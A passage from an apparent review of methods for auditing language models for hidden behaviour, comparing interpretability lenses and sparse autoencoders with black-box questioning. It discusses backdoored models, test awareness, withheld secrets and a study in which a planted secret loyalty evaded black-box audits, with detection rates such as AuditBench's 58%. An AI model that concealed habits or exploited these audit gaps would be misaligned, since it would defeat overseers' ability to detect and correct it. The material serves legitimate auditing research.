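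Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for odd behaviour instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

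Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or written descriptions of internal vectors than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the written descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

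This is the best evidence so far on natural behaviour, but it didn't include any lens, and it excluded activation patching and steering because these would come close to running the experiment itself. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from discovering a hidden habit, so the results may differ from earlier ones partly for reasons other than the behaviour being natural. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) provides an intermediate case by using Chinese models that withhold information because of censorship, so the researchers didn't have to plant a secret.

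### The right words and the right architecture

A lens returns words, so its score depends on someone knowing which words matter. In the study of test awareness, changing the word list used for scoring moved the Jacobian lens from near chance to first place. In the backdoor study, the researchers chose "whale" and similar targets by comparing answers to triggered prompts, which a real auditor could not do. The rank of a known word measures whether the evidence is in the lens's output, but not whether an auditor would notice it among thousands of other words.

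The choice of models may favour internal methods. Cywiński and colleagues used models for which sparse autoencoders already existed, and Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma partly for its interpretability tools. None of these comparisons includes a model with several residual streams or with attention over earlier layers, and a lens would need adapting before it could be used on either. Suppose a lens works on only half of the models that need an audit, and reveals the secret in 60% of those. It then succeeds on 30% of all the models, so a questioning technique that succeeds on 50% of every kind of model is more useful.

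The models' architecture may also have limited what the lenses could detect in the two studies on Qwen3.5. Many layers in that family replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a recurrent state. Wang and Reid found that recurrent states in Mamba models can hold concepts that are missing from the residual stream. The lenses read only the stream, so some of the missing evidence of test awareness could have been in the state.

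### What access an audit needs

Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little, because an auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the internal computation, and retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that outside tests work on any architecture, show how the system actually behaves, and carry fewer risks than handing over the model. It also asks when more access is necessary.

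The comparisons support trying simple methods first. Questioning the model usually worked at least as well as reading the residual stream, and an auditor who skips it can't tell whether an internal tool added anything. But this evidence doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the comparisons mostly tested ways of reading internal vectors and hardly tested retraining or gradient-based searches for failures, which also require the weights. Some of the black-box techniques that did best also need more control over the conversation's format than an ordinary chat service allows.

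Outside tests can also miss a behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors failed to detect a planted loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and knowing this raised detection only modestly.

An auditor should therefore trust a clean result only as far as the method's success rate justifies. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden habit, and the auditor uses the best tool in *AuditBench*, which finds 58% of habits. If the tool never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to 30%. On the hardest group of models, where tools succeeded 22% of the time on average, finding nothing lowers it only to 44%.
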